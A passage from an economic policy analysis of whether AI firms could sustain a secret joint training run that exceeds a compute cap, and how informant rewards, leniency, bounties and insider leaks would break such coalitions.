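| 4 | 51% | 69% | none suffices |
| 5 | 63% | 86% | none suffices |
| 6 | 72% | 97% | none suffices |
| 7 | 77% | none suffices | none suffices |

With a reward of 30 per cent, collusion among six firms is still formally stable, but each firm must be 97 per cent sure that each of the other five will not defect. Few companies could be that sure of a competitor. In practice, the limit under that reward is probably four or five firms, and it could be lower.

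Immunity also matters more here than in the basic condition. Without leniency, an informant would pay the same fine as everyone else, so a firm would gain nothing by reporting first and would not need to trust its partners. Once the authority offers immunity to one firm, a member of a six-firm coalition needs 72 per cent confidence in each partner. Immunity alone can break up a profitable coalition only if its members do not trust one another.

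The thresholds for three or more firms assume that partners decide independently. If the two partners in the three-firm case always did the same thing, perhaps because they shared a law firm or read the same warning signs, the threshold under the full reward would fall from 70 to 40 per cent, because the third firm would have only one decision to worry about instead of two.

These results also depend on the rule for multiple reports. Sauvagnat's proposal to grant amnesty only when exactly one member reports would prevent planned mass confessions, but in this game it would also remove the firms' need to trust one another. A firm whose partner reported would pay the fine whether or not it also reported, so fear of the partner reporting would give it no reason to report. An authority that expected partners to distrust one another would do better to keep paying one informant when several firms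 report.

### The race to report

Risk dominance is a common criterion for judging which of two equilibria is likelier. In a symmetric game between two firms, the risk-dominant action is the one that is better for a firm that thinks its partner is equally likely to report or stay silent. Silence is risk-dominant if the trust threshold is below 50 per cent. The two-firm coalition with a threshold of 19 per cent is well below that limit. The pair in the first payoff table, who got 100 each from mutual silence and 60 from reporting alone, had a threshold of about 72 per cent, so their silence was a fragile equilibrium.

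The theory of global games, which studies players who each see a slightly different estimate of the same fact, justifies this criterion. Marshall and colleagues apply it to leniency. In their model, the authority opens an investigation into two firms, and each firm's lawyers estimate the chance of conviction if nobody confesses. A firm with a very high estimate applies for leniency whatever it expects its partner to do. A firm with a slightly lower estimate knows that its partner's may well be higher, so it applies too, and the same reasoning extends to still lower estimates. Similarly, a firm with a very low estimate stays silent whatever its partner does, and similar reasoning extends silence to higher estimates. The two ranges meet at a single threshold, where risk dominance switches from silence to confession.

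Their threshold can be written as

c = 1 − s(4 − m)/(4 − 2m)

Here c is the chance of conviction above which firms apply for leniency, s is the value of leniency as a fraction of what a firm keeps if it escapes conviction, and m is the probability that a firm's internal inquiry finds enough evidence to apply. If s is 20 per cent and m is 75 per cent, firms apply once the chance of conviction passes 74 per cent. A firm that knew its partner could not apply would wait until 80 per cent, so fear that the partner will apply accounts for the whole difference.

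Marshall and colleagues borrow two terms from Harrington (2011), who modelled how members of a cartel that has ended decide whether to disclose it. Under the prosecution effect, a firm confesses because the authority would probably convict it anyway. Under the pre-emption effect, it confesses only because another firm might do so first. More generous leniency strengthens both effects. A higher m strengthens the pre-emption effect, since a partner with good evidence is a more credible threat.

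Some cartels have tried to lower m. Members of the organic peroxides cartel in Europe kept their market-sharing figures on paper at the offices of a Swiss consultancy, AC Treuhand, and did not let the papers leave the premises. The precaution failed because two members obtained the original 1971 agreement from the consultancy while preparing their leniency applications. Firms training a model together would find it even harder to avoid holding evidence, since their computers would have to exchange data throughout the run.

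The training example has both effects. With two firms and a reward equal to the partner's fine, a firm that fully trusts its partner reports only if it puts the chance of outside detection above 71 per cent. The threshold falls to 57 per cent if it thinks its partner is equally likely to report or stay silent. The argument that starts from high estimates and works down therefore predicts that both firms report above 57 per cent. Below that level the theory makes no prediction, because it would need a situation in which a firm stays silent even if it expects its partner to report. Marshall and colleagues' model has such a situation because a partner may turn out to lack evidence, but in the training example every partner can always prove its case.

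For the same reason, their conclusion that leniency achieves nothing unless firms see some risk of prosecution applies only partly here. It holds in their model, where leniency is worth less than the collusive gain and the partner may have no proof to hand over. If every partner has proof, fear of one another alone can make firms report, though something must still trigger that fear.

Global games provide a broader test for coalitions of more than two firms. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) applies it to British hospital staff deciding whether to support a colleague's report. A person on the borderline between two choices treats every level of support among the others as equally likely. By analogy, a firm in a three-firm coalition would give equal odds to having zero, one or two silent partners. If the informant receives all the fines, silence is worth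 an average of $0.5 billion and reporting about $0.83 billion, so the firm reports. With 30 per cent of the fines, reporting loses slightly on average and the firm stays silent.

By this test, coalitions are stable with up to two firms under the full reward, three under the 30 per cent reward and six under immunity alone, compared with three, six and more than 100 under the basic condition. Neither paper proves that the test applies to a game with these payoffs, so it is a rough guide. But it describes firms that know little about one another's intentions better than the assumption that every firm expects the others to stay silent.

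An outside event usually starts the race to apply for leniency. Marshall and colleagues interviewed American defence lawyers, who estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of leniency applications come after the Department of Justice has opened an investigation. Subpoenas typically reach all the firms on the same day, so each knows that the others are consulting lawyers. Applications made before an investigation tend to begin with a discovery inside one firm, and a race is then unusual. The estimate is an impression rather than a count, but it fits the theory, in which partners can stay silent indefinitely if they have no new reason to suspect one another.

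An authority can start a race to confess even with a weak case. In Sauvagnat's model, the authority knows how good its evidence is, but the firms do not. It may open an investigation that has no chance of finding proof by itself, and firms may still confess because they cannot tell it apart from a serious one. An inspector who visits one site of a hidden training run might also prompt firms to confess, even without understanding what the chips there were doing.

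### Where other research draws the line

*A Simple Model of Imperfect Competition* (Selten, 1973), written long before authorities offered leniency, puts the dividing line between few and many firms at five. Firms in the model first decide, without knowing the others' decisions, whether to take part in cartel talks. Those that do may agree binding limits on output, and then all the firms choose how much to sell. The probability of an effective cartel is 100 per cent for two to four firms, about 22 per cent for five, about 1 per cent for six or seven, and below 0.01 per cent for ten or more.

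A cartel raises the price for all firms, including those that did not join. If the members split a monopoly profit of 100 equally, four members earn 25 each. A member that left while the others kept restricting their output would also earn 25, so it has nothing to gain by leaving. Five members would earn only 20 each, but an outsider would still earn 25, so each firm would rather stay out and let the others restrict their output.

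Selten's dividing line happens to be close to the limits in the training example, but much of his mechanism does not apply to training coalitions. Members of Selten's cartels cannot break an agreement, while members of a training coalition may defect. Also, unlike a firm outside a cartel, a firm outside a training coalition gains nothing from the members' restraint. It has a reason to join because its competitors have a better model.

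Laboratory experiments suggest an even lower limit for firms that cannot talk to one another. In *Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004), participants acted as firms choosing output in Cournot markets of different sizes. *Institutional authority and collusion* (Sonntag and Zizzo, 2014) reports that pairs in these experiments colluded quite well, and that the ability to collude fell almost linearly as the number of firms rose. In markets of four or more, participants produced more than the Nash equilibrium predicts, so they competed harder than firms pursuing only their own profit would.

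Later experiments mostly produced similar results. *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* reports that Roux and Thöni (2015) replicated the difference between two and four firms when participants could not punish one another. Waichman and colleagues (2014) found collusion more often in pairs than in groups of three when participants could not communicate, though the difference was not statistically significant among managers.

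But companies cannot train a model together without communicating. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) compared Cournot markets of two, four and six firms, with and without non-binding written messages. Smaller groups colluded more when participants could not send messages, but the number of firms had no significant effect on outcomes when they could. Larger groups also gained more profit from being able to communicate. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) made similar comparisons in markets where firms set prices, and found that communication raised profits at every group size, with the largest gains in medium-sized industries.

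The finding that collusion is rare among four firms therefore has little bearing on a secret training run, because the obstacle in those experiments is difficulty coordinating, which conversation largely removes. A non-significant difference does not prove that six firms collude as easily as two, but it does mean that an authority should not count on a coalition of six failing to coordinate. The case that larger coalitions are weaker rests on the incentive to inform, which these comparisons did not test. Experiments with paid informants provide more direct evidence.

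### How many partners would a coalition want?

If smaller coalitions are safer, the firms need a reason to add another, such as a shortage of untracked chips or specialists, or fear of what a rival might do outside the coalition.

A recruitment result from Ercole's model applies here. The model describes hospital staff who secretly agree to discredit a whistleblower by filing complaints. They need a certain number of people to convince management, and anyone beyond that number adds nothing. If each participant later discloses the plot independently with probability r, a plot among m people stays secret with probability (1 − r)^m. With r at 10 per cent, four people keep the secret with a probability of about 66 per cent and eight with about 43 per cent. The conspirators therefore do best with the smallest group that can convince management. An amnesty raises r, which reduces the chance of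 secrecy by a larger proportion in larger groups.

Ercole cites a case at the Countess of Chester Hospital in which an employment tribunal found that the chairman and three directors had conspired to remove a chief executive who had raised concerns. A group of four is consistent with the theory, but this is a single case, known only because the secret came out. The model also assumes that willing conspirators can find one another and communicate safely.

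A training coalition would have stronger reasons to stay small than the hospital staff in Ercole's model, where a new participant does not reduce the others' benefit or make them more likely to talk. If the coalition divided a fixed gain, each new member would reduce the others' shares. If the authority paid informants out of the fines, each new member would also increase the reward for informing on the group.

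Extra chips may improve the model, so a coalition has no sharp minimum size beyond which more partners are useless. Whether it stays stable as it grows depends on how much each new partner adds to the joint gain. Three firms sharing $12 billion would lose nothing by accepting a fourth that raised the joint gain to $16 billion. Silence would still be worth $3.5 billion to each firm, so the coalition would survive a $3 billion reward for defecting, equal to all of the partners' fines. A fifth firm that added another $4 billion would leave each share unchanged but raise the reward to $4 billion, and the coalition would break. To keep five firms silent, the joint gain would have to reach about $22.8 billion, so the fifth firm would have to add about $6.8 billion.

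Few partners are likely to be worth that much for their hardware alone, since Rahman's estimates imply that even a far larger budget adds relatively little useful compute to a dispersed run. Recruiting rivals also has diminishing returns, because part of the run's commercial value is a lead over developers that obey the cap, and few leading developers are left to overtake once most have joined.

Recruiting another firm is dangerous because the partners must tell it something about the run to persuade it to join. A firm that declines has committed no offence and has no share to lose, so it can report the run at once if the reward is open to outsiders. The partners would probably approach only firms they were confident would accept, which rules out many that could supply chips.

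A coalition can therefore form only if the number of firms it needs is no greater than the number that can trust one another to stay silent. An authority can use chip tracking to raise the number needed and rewards for informants to lower the number that can trust one another. Suppose a run requires 10,000 untracked chips and each firm can divert 4,000, so three firms are enough. If tighter registration cuts the amount each can divert to 2,500, the run needs four. If the joint gain is still $12 billion and the authority gives an informant all of its partners' fines, the coalition is then impossible. If the authority gives only 30 per cent, four firms can still collude, but each must be 69 per cent sure that each partner will stay silent, instead of 44 per cent.

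## Can the firms hold the group together with time, threats or payments?

In the calculations so far, each firm decides only once whether to report. But on Rahman's assumptions, a dispersed run would take about two years, and a partner could report on any day of it. That time also lets the partners punish, reward or pay one another.

### Why repeated dealings hold a cartel together

Economists usually explain cartels as repeated games, in which the same firms face the same choice period after period. Cooperation then depends on how much a firm values future profit, which is measured by the discount factor, the δ in Chen and Rey's formula. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, derive the standard result. Suppose n firms with equal costs sell the same product at an agreed price and split a profit of π equally in each period. A firm that slightly undercuts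 the others takes the whole of π once, but the price war that follows leaves it with nothing. Keeping to the agreement brings it π/n in every period, which is worth π/[n(1 − δ)] today. The cartel therefore survives only if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain a cartel, three need 0.67 and six need 0.83. The threshold rises because each firm in a larger cartel has a smaller share to protect and can take more sales from its partners by defecting. But firms that discount the future by 3 per cent a quarter have a quarterly discount factor of about 0.97, which would be enough to sustain a cartel of 33. On this theory, patient firms that can react to one another every quarter could collude in far larger groups than the limits calculated above for a training coalition would allow.

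Such a cartel can also resist very large rewards. Aubert and colleagues calculate the smallest reward that would make a member report. It equals the future profit the member gives up minus its immediate gain from betraying the others, and it grows without limit as δ approaches 1. If collusion adds $0.1 billion a quarter to a firm's profit, reporting costs the firm about $3.2 billion in future profit when δ is 0.97 and $9.9 billion when δ is 0.99.

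Little of this applies to a single training run. Cartel members keep to their agreement because they fear losing future cooperation, but a training run ends, and if one member reports the group, it dissolves at once and the informant may never deal with its partners again. A member has only its share of the current run to lose. Ivaldi and colleagues make a similar point about a market on the verge of collapse, where firms can barely discipline one another because almost no future profit is at stake.

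### When is the temptation greatest?

That share is worth less at the start of the run than at the end. Suppose again that three firms each expect $4 billion, but receive it only after eight quarters. In each quarter the authority has a 2 per cent chance of finding the run unaided, and the firms discount the future by 3 per cent. The share is then worth 4 × (0.98/1.03)⁸, or about $2.7 billion, at the start. The risk of a $1 billion fine per firm lowers the value of staying silent to about $2.6 billion, compared with $3.5 billion when the firms decided once and received their shares immediately.

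With a higher fine, the delay can determine whether the coalition holds. If each firm were fined $1.5 billion, an informant who received both partners' fines would collect $3 billion. In the one-decision game, silence would be worth $3.45 billion, so the coalition would hold. Over eight quarters, silence would be worth only $2.5 billion at the start, so each firm would rather report on the first day.

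The next table compares this flat reward with a growing one. In the second, the fine on each firm starts at $0.25 billion and rises by the same amount each quarter as the run gets larger and the evidence accumulates. The informant again receives both partners' fines. The value of silence is the same under both schemes to one decimal place.

| Quarters completed | Value of silence | Flat reward | Growing reward |
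|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.5bn | $3bn | $0.5bn |
| 2 | $2.8bn | $3bn | $1.5bn |
| 4 | $3.2bn | $3bn | $2.5bn |
| 6 | $3.6bn | $3bn | $3.5bn |
| 7 | $3.8bn | $3bn | $4bn |

The flat reward is most tempting at the start and stops being tempting after about nine months, while the growing reward becomes worth taking only in the last quarter. However, firms that foresee this may report earlier. If all three report after seven quarters, each has a one-in-three chance of collecting $4 billion and a two-in-three chance of paying $2 billion, for an expected payoff of zero. A firm that expects such a race would do better to report a quarter earlier for $3.5 billion. Its partners can make the same calculation, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier quarter, back to the first day, when even $0.5 billion is better than the expected payoff from a race.

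This reasoning works only if each firm expects the others to follow it. A firm that thinks its partners are less far-sighted has a reason to wait, because every quarter adds $0.5 billion to the reward. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, suggests a bounty that rises with the time since the crime, so that hard cases pay more than easy ones. Under a compute limit, that could encourage an informant to let a dangerous run approach completion. A flat reward avoids the problem, but a firm that reports on the first day can prove less, because the coalition has not yet performed enough operations to exceed the cap. An authority that wanted early reports would have to pay for evidence of the plan or of an unregistered cluster.

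The timing of costs also matters, because a firm deciding whether to report should count only the money it has yet to spend. Suppose each firm must contribute $1 billion, somewhat less than a third of the hardware cost of Rahman's largest run, in eight quarterly payments. With the fine back at $1 billion, the payments still to come reduce the value of silence on the first day from $2.6 billion to $1.7 billion. A reward of $2 billion would then break the coalition. After two quarters, silence would be worth $2.2 billion and the coalition would hold. The firms could avoid this early risk by all paying in advance, although each would then have to trust the others with its money.

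After the run ends, a firm's incentive to stay silent depends on when it receives the gain. If each firm receives its $4 billion at once and the authority cannot take it back, a firm has nothing to lose by reporting and can collect the reward as well. A firm has a reason to stay silent if its income continues only while the secret holds. At the same rates of detection and discounting, $0.2 billion a quarter for ever would make silence worth about $3.5 billion at every date. But income from an AI model would probably fall as newer models appeared. If it started at $1 billion a quarter and shrank by a fifth each quarter, silence would be worth $3.6 billion when training finished and less than $2 billion three quarters later. An authority could therefore still receive useful reports about completed runs if it kept the reward on offer.

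A coalition that planned a series of runs would have more to lose. If another eight-quarter run always followed the last, the value of silence at the start would rise from $2.6 billion to about $7.8 billion. If each run had an even chance of leading to another, that value would be $3.8 billion. This works only if the firms don't know which run will be the last. If they do know, and a reward is large enough to break up the final run, they have no future run to protect during the one before it, so that run breaks up too, and so on back to the first.

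Success could also end the firms' repeated dealings. Ivaldi and colleagues study two firms in a market where, in each period, one of them may make an innovation that drives the other out. If this happens with probability ρ, the discount factor needed for collusion rises from 0.5 to 1/[2(1 − ρ)]. It is about 0.63 when ρ is 20 per cent, and no discount factor is high enough when ρ is above 50 per cent. A training coalition exists to produce a major innovation, so its members have good reason to doubt that they will still need one another afterwards.

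### Holding evidence against one another

Partners who cannot use the courts sometimes make themselves trustworthy by giving their partners proof of their own wrongdoing. *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, an experimental study, describes this as a way for rule-breakers to use the rule's enforcers to police their agreements, since anyone who cheats risks being reported.

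Immunity makes that threat believable, as the earlier example of a firm cheated of its share showed. Buccirossi and Spagnolo (2005), in *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions*, find the same effect in a one-off deal in which an entrepreneur pays a bribe and an official then performs an illegal favour. The two may even create evidence on purpose, accepting a higher risk of detection so that a party who is cheated can credibly threaten to report the other.

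In a training coalition, a firm that supplied chips at the start could use such evidence against a partner that controlled the model at the end. Buccirossi and Spagnolo find two ways for an authority to avoid helping such deals. It can keep an informant's fine above what the informant would expect to pay if it stayed silent, which makes leniency less attractive to every informant. Or it can offer at least one party a reward larger than the most that party could expect to gain from the deal, so that the party can no longer credibly promise to stay silent.

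The evidence that partners hold against each other deters cheating much better than it deters reporting for a reward. Once a firm has immunity for the training run, its partners' evidence about that run cannot hurt it. They would need evidence of something else, such as bribery or an unrelated cartel. Spagnolo (2016), a policy brief on corruption, proposes removing this threat with a single office where firms and individuals could report several crimes at once and receive leniency for all of them. If a compute authority lacked the power to grant such leniency, the informant could still be prosecuted for the other crimes.

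Collecting evidence also increases the damage from a raid. In *How to organize crime*, Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008) analyse how spreading information through a criminal group can build trust but also make the group more vulnerable to the police. Their model accounts for both hierarchies and small cells. Partners in a training run might prefer cells, but they would need to know enough about one another's sites to make the computers work together.

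Firms may keep records for their own reasons too. Aubert and colleagues consider two colluding firms that know an innovation by one of them could end the arrangement at any time, at which point both would rush to report. If a firm expects its partner to keep evidence, it keeps its own when

R ≥ [(1 − ε)ρ/ε − 1]F

where ε is the chance of the innovation in each period and, in this formula, ρ is the chance of an audit. If both are 10 per cent, a firm keeps its evidence even when reporting would still cost it a tenth of the full fine. Aubert and colleagues find that collusion is nevertheless harder to sustain than it would be if the firms destroyed everything, because a firm that cheats its partner can use the same evidence to claim the reward.

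### Deposits and shareholdings

A deposit gives an informant something to lose that immunity cannot restore. Suppose each firm hands over an amount D, which it forfeits if it reports and recovers if it stays silent, even if the authority finds the run by other means. Reporting is then worth R − D, so the coalition is stable if

(1 − p)V/n − pF ≥ R − D

A deposit of D raises the reward needed to break the coalition by exactly D. In the original three-firm example, where the firms decide once, a $1 billion deposit would raise the threshold from $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion. If the firms also lost their deposits when outsiders detected them, the increase would be $0.9 billion.

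Deposits could make larger groups possible, but the amount each firm must deposit rises quickly with the size of the group. With a joint gain of $12 billion and a reward equal to all the partners' fines, each member of a group of four would need to deposit about $0.4 billion. In a group of five, each would need to deposit $1.9 billion. In a group of six, each would need to deposit $3.3 billion, more than the $2 billion share it hoped to receive from the run.

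Someone must hold the deposited money, and a partner who held it could keep it by claiming that the depositor had talked. No court would order its return. An outside custodian would have the same temptation and would also know enough to report the coalition. Criminals sometimes pay a third party whose reputation depends on enforcing deals. Buccirossi and Spagnolo, for example, cite research on the Mafia's role in stabilising Sicilian cartels. Large technology companies might have trouble buying that service, and more trouble explaining it to their auditors.

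The holder must also know who informed. If the authority conceals the source, the partners can agree to forfeit every deposit whenever the run comes to light, but this punishes loyal partners along with the informant and gives whoever receives the money a reason to expose the run. More simply, if the authority can trace the deposit, it can seize the fund and refund the informant, and a full refund cancels the effect of D.

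Shares in a partner's business work like a deposit but need no custodian. Ivaldi and colleagues note that cross-ownership reduces the gain from undercutting a rival, and that members of a joint venture can punish a cheat by investing less in the venture. Suppose one firm in the three-firm coalition owned a fifth of each partner. If everyone stayed silent, its shares would earn it $1.4 billion, a fifth of the partners' expected gains. If it reported, the shares would cost it $0.4 billion, a fifth of the partners' fines. The reward needed to make it report would therefore rise by $1.8 billion, from $3.5 billion to $5.3 billion.

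The firms' stakes in one another would deter reporting even more if exposure also destroyed the partners' lawful businesses. But a firm could sell its shares before reporting, unless the partners restricted sales. Large holdings between leading developers would also attract attention from investors and competition authorities, which would help the compute authority decide where to look. If the partners merged completely, none of them could report the others, although their staff still could.

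### Retaliation in other markets

The largest AI developers also compete in other businesses and sell services to one another. Ivaldi and colleagues show that contact across several markets can make collusion easier. In their example, two firms are alone in one market and face a third firm in another. Three equal firms would normally need a discount factor of at least 0.67 to collude, but the two can sustain collusion in both markets at 0.6. They give the third firm a larger share of the market all three serve, and the two keep colluding there because defecting would lose them profits in the market they have to themselves.

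Partners in a training run could also threaten an informant's other businesses. If they could reduce its profit by $50 million a quarter indefinitely, the losses would have a present value of about $1.7 billion at a 3 per cent quarterly discount rate, and the reward for informing would have to be that much larger. Ivaldi and colleagues mention a European case in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete with a targeted rival. A cloud provider might similarly cut its prices to an informant's customers or refuse to renew a contract.

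According to Ivaldi and colleagues, retaliation deters betrayal only if it hurts the target enough and the other firms still want to carry it out afterwards. In a continuing cartel, a price war can restore discipline. Once a partner's report has ended a training coalition, the others have no discipline to restore, so they would be giving up revenue for revenge or for a reputation that might protect a future conspiracy. The penalties might also leave them too weak to retaliate. A large company could still retaliate after a $1 billion fine, but not after losing its charter under Sanders and Casar's bill, because it would no longer have a business.

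Aubert and colleagues observe that secret reporting reduces the risk of retaliation but also makes the promised reward less reliable, because the authority could more easily go back on its word. When the informant is a firm, secrecy might not last anyway, because the others can guess which firm talked if the authority fines every partner except one.

### Paying a partner to stay silent

If one firm is about to report, its partners may offer to pay it to stay quiet. This can work when only one firm is tempted, as in the earlier example where the others kept a doubting partner loyal by giving it a larger share. It does not work when the reward for reporting tempts every member.

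In the four-firm coalition with a joint gain of $12 billion and a reward equal to all the partners' fines, each firm expects $2.6 billion from staying silent and can get $3 billion by reporting. The first firm to threaten a report therefore needs an extra $0.4 billion to stay silent. Its partners would be willing to pay, since each would lose $3.6 billion if it reported. But after paying, they gain less from silence, and each can make the same threat. Keeping all four silent would take $3 billion each, or $12 billion in total, while their combined expected gain from silence is only $10.4 billion. Payments between members can correct an unequal division of that gain, but they don't increase the total.

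A firm paid in advance could report the group the next day and keep both the payment and the reward for reporting. Its partners would therefore want to pay at the end of the run, so until then the recipient would have little more than a promise of a larger share.

### Paying off a bounty hunter

An outsider who finds the run poses a different problem for the coalition because the outsider has no share to lose. *The Catches*, from Extinction Bounties, a website that advocates bounties to deter dangerous technology, gives the example of a laboratory that secretly trains a dangerous model. The laboratory faces a $50 million fine, and the bounty hunter who found it could claim $10 million. The laboratory offers the hunter $15 million to stay silent.

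If the hunter accepts, the hunter gains an extra $5 million and the laboratory saves $35 million. Any payment between $10 million and $50 million would leave both better off, and $30 million would split the gain evenly. Extinction Bounties' *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties* traces the upper limit to the legal economists William Landes and Richard Posner, who noted that a blackmailer can extract as much as the offender would pay to avoid punishment. The limit could be higher here, because the laboratory would also pay to save the value of the run. In the three-firm example, a report costs each member $4.5 billion, which is the $3.5 billion value of silence plus the $1 billion fine. Together they would pay a lone hunter up to $13.5 billion, far more than the $3 billion the authority would collect in fines.

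Hanson's *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* discusses payments for silence as a weakness of a proposed system in which insured offenders pay fines and private hunters earn bounties for proving violations. The offender cannot be sure that other hunters will not obtain the same evidence, perhaps by buying it from the hunter it has just paid. The hunter may also have no evidence and be recording the negotiation to create some. Since a hunter can always ask for more, the offender has to spread its payments over time. Hanson expects these obstacles to leave hunters with much less than the full fine on average.

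The chance that someone else reports anyway limits what the offender will pay. Let s be the probability of that, F the offender's fine and B the bounty. If the offender cares only about the fine, silence is worth at most (1 − s)F to it, so a deal is possible only if

s ≤ 1 − B/F

In the published example, the two can therefore agree on a price unless the chance of another report is above 80 per cent. If other hunters each had an independent 20 per cent chance of reporting, it would take eight of them to rule out every deal. Raising the bounty to $40 million would lower the limit from 80 to 20 per cent, and two such hunters would then be enough. A higher bounty therefore competes with the bribe and also reduces how much competition among hunters the authority needs.

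Paying the $15 million in instalments would recreate a repeated game between the laboratory and the hunter, who would have a reason to report as soon as the remaining payments were worth less than the $10 million bounty. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to keep paying for as long as the bounty remained available. At a 3 per cent discount rate and with a 2 per cent chance each quarter that someone else exposes the run, that would mean about $0.5 million a quarter indefinitely. The laboratory could easily afford this, but every payment would leave another record.

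In an earlier post, *Blackmail Enforces Law*, Hanson viewed blackmail more favourably. He argued that an associate who discovers a crime can extract close to the cash value of the punishment, so blackmail might punish more offenders than the police do, and at lower cost. That argument is weak for a compute limit, because the laboratory can pay the blackmailer and continue training, which leaves the public exposed to the risk that the cap was meant to prevent.

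Hanson later partly reversed this position. If fines must be much larger than bounties, say more than three times as large, Hanson would ban these deals and most contact between hunters and the offenders' insurers. The fine in the published example is five times the bounty. A drawback of the ban is that a hunter who suspected a crime was about to happen could no longer sell a warning to the insurer. The ban would also be harder to enforce against amateurs who came across evidence by chance.

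Raising the bounty closer to the fine would remove much of the need for a ban. Hanson objects that competition among hunters pushes their costs up towards the bounty, so if the bounty nearly equals the fine, the hunting itself may cause most of the harm on which the fine is based. This matters less where the harm could be catastrophic and the fine is based only on what an offender can pay. An authority enforcing a compute limit could therefore reasonably offer outsiders most of the fine, and a group of partners would then have to outbid it for every person who found them.

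## How much do employees and contractors weaken the secret?

Most of the people in a position to report a secret training run would be working on it. The calculations so far have treated each firm as a single decision-maker weighing its share of the gain against a reward. A firm's engineers, chip buyers and site managers face a different choice because none of them will receive the firm's share, a third of $12 billion.

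### The price of silence

Aubert and colleagues extend their model to individuals by having the authority offer a bounty and immunity from personal punishment to an employee who brings evidence of collusion. A colluding firm then has to pay its informed employees to stay silent. The authority would pay only the first to report, but any of them could be first, so the firm must pay each one the equivalent of the whole bounty.

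The three firms in the example share a joint gain of $12 billion and face fines of $1 billion each. If the authority pays an informant 10 per cent of all the fines, an insider could claim $300 million. A firm that expects $3.5 billion from silence would ignore that sum, but few employees would. The firms would have to pay $12.3 billion to match it for 41 insiders, which is more than their joint gain, while the authority would never owe more than $300 million.

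The firms would probably stop at a slightly lower number of insiders. After allowing for outside detection, they expect to gain $10.5 billion between them, enough for 35 payments, so they would not start a run that needed 36 insiders. Once the run was under way, a report would also cost them $3 billion in fines, so they might pay up to 45 people to prevent one.

All this assumes that each insider is certain to collect $300 million. To collect that much, an insider must be the first to report, hold evidence that convicts all three firms, and trust the authority to pay. An engineer who could incriminate only one firm would expect $100 million. One who could incriminate all three, but saw only a 20 per cent chance of being paid, would accept $60 million for silence if they cared only about the average payout. Silence from 41 such people would cost about $2.5 billion, and the firms would have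 to pay 200 of them to use up the joint gain. Most people also prefer a certain sum to a gamble with a higher average payout. If each of the 41 insiders settled for $10 million, the firms would pay $410 million, which they could easily afford.

B in the model is the bounty minus the expected loss from retaliation, which could be large for senior AI staff. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) cites a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Someone who expected to lose that much by reporting would have a net gain of only $200 million from the bounty. Like the deposits discussed earlier, shares in the employer would also discourage reporting, because exposure would reduce their value.

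Fear of prison raises the amount a firm must pay insiders to stay silent, because they risk prosecution if outsiders find the run and can avoid that risk by informing in exchange for immunity. Aubert and colleagues cite two American antitrust officials who considered the threat of prison for executives a major reason for the success of the US leniency programme. Sanders and Casar's bill, with its sentences of up to 20 years, would give insiders a similar reason to report even without a bounty.

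As with a bounty hunter, the firms could not safely pay an insider everything at once. In Aubert and colleagues' model, the firm pays a regular bonus for as long as the employee stays silent, and the rest when the employee leaves. With the same 3 per cent discount rate and 2 per cent quarterly chance of exposure as before, each insider would need about $15 million a quarter to turn down a guaranteed $300 million. For 41 people, the firms would have to pay about $600 million a quarter and hide it from their auditors.

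### When staff costs make a firm report

Hush payments also change the firm's own decision. In Aubert and colleagues' model, a firm that betrays its partners without leniency still faces prosecution, so it must go on paying its staff. With permanent employees, the bounty then makes collusion less profitable but no easier to break. Leniency lets a firm escape both the fine and the hush payments by reporting, and collusion breaks down when

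B > R*/k

Here k is the number of the firm's employees who know the secret, and R* is the smallest reward that would make the firm report if it did not have to pay anyone to stay silent.

In the three-firm example, R* is $3.5 billion. With 12 insiders at each firm, the threshold is about $292 million, so a $300 million bounty would make each firm report in exchange for immunity alone. Without hush payments, immunity had that effect only at a fine of $36 billion per firm. If the authority also gave an informing firm 30 per cent of its partners' fines, ten insiders at each firm would be enough to break the coalition, or six if it gave the firm all of those fines. These numbers again depend on insiders being confident of collecting the bounty.

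The firms would respond by telling fewer people and keeping those people for as long as possible. Aubert and colleagues show that a colluding firm may keep an unproductive employee, or restrict information even though this makes it less efficient, to save on hush payments. Dismissing 12 informed engineers could cost a firm in the example $3.6 billion. A long training run would make such costs harder to avoid, because some staff would want to leave before it ended.

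Employees who know of no collusion may also start looking for it. In the model, an employee searches for evidence if the bounty, multiplied by the chance of finding collusion, exceeds the cost of the search. If an employee expected searching to do $1 million of damage to their career prospects, a $300 million bounty would make the search worthwhile on average once that chance passed a third of 1 per cent. A guilty firm may therefore spend money on looking normal, which further reduces its profit. Aubert and colleagues accept that law-abiding firms could suffer too, if staff hunted for evidence instead of working or stopped trusting one another.

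### A small chance of a leak, many times over

People also disclose secrets out of anger, conscience or carelessness, and no payment removes those risks completely. Ercole's formula for the hospital plot also gives the chance that m insiders keep a training run secret, if each independently leaks with probability r:

(1 − r)^m

A training run might involve many more people than the hospital plot, so even a small r matters.

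| Insiders | r = 1% | r = 0.1% | r = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 70 | 49% | 93% | 99% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 2,000 | almost none | 14% | 82% |

If each person who knows the secret independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, there is about an even chance of exposure once 70 people know. If each person's chance is 0.1 per cent, it takes nearly 700 people to reach the same risk.

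The prospect of a leak also makes firms more willing to report, since someone on their own staff or a partner's may do so first. In the three-firm example, a firm offered all of its partners' fines does better to report if it thinks the total chance of discovery is above 40 per cent. If the chance of outside detection is 10 per cent and each insider has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, 41 insiders raise the total above 40 per cent. Reporting becomes the better choice at 103 insiders if the reward is 30 per cent of the partners' fines, and at 150 if the firm is offered only immunity.

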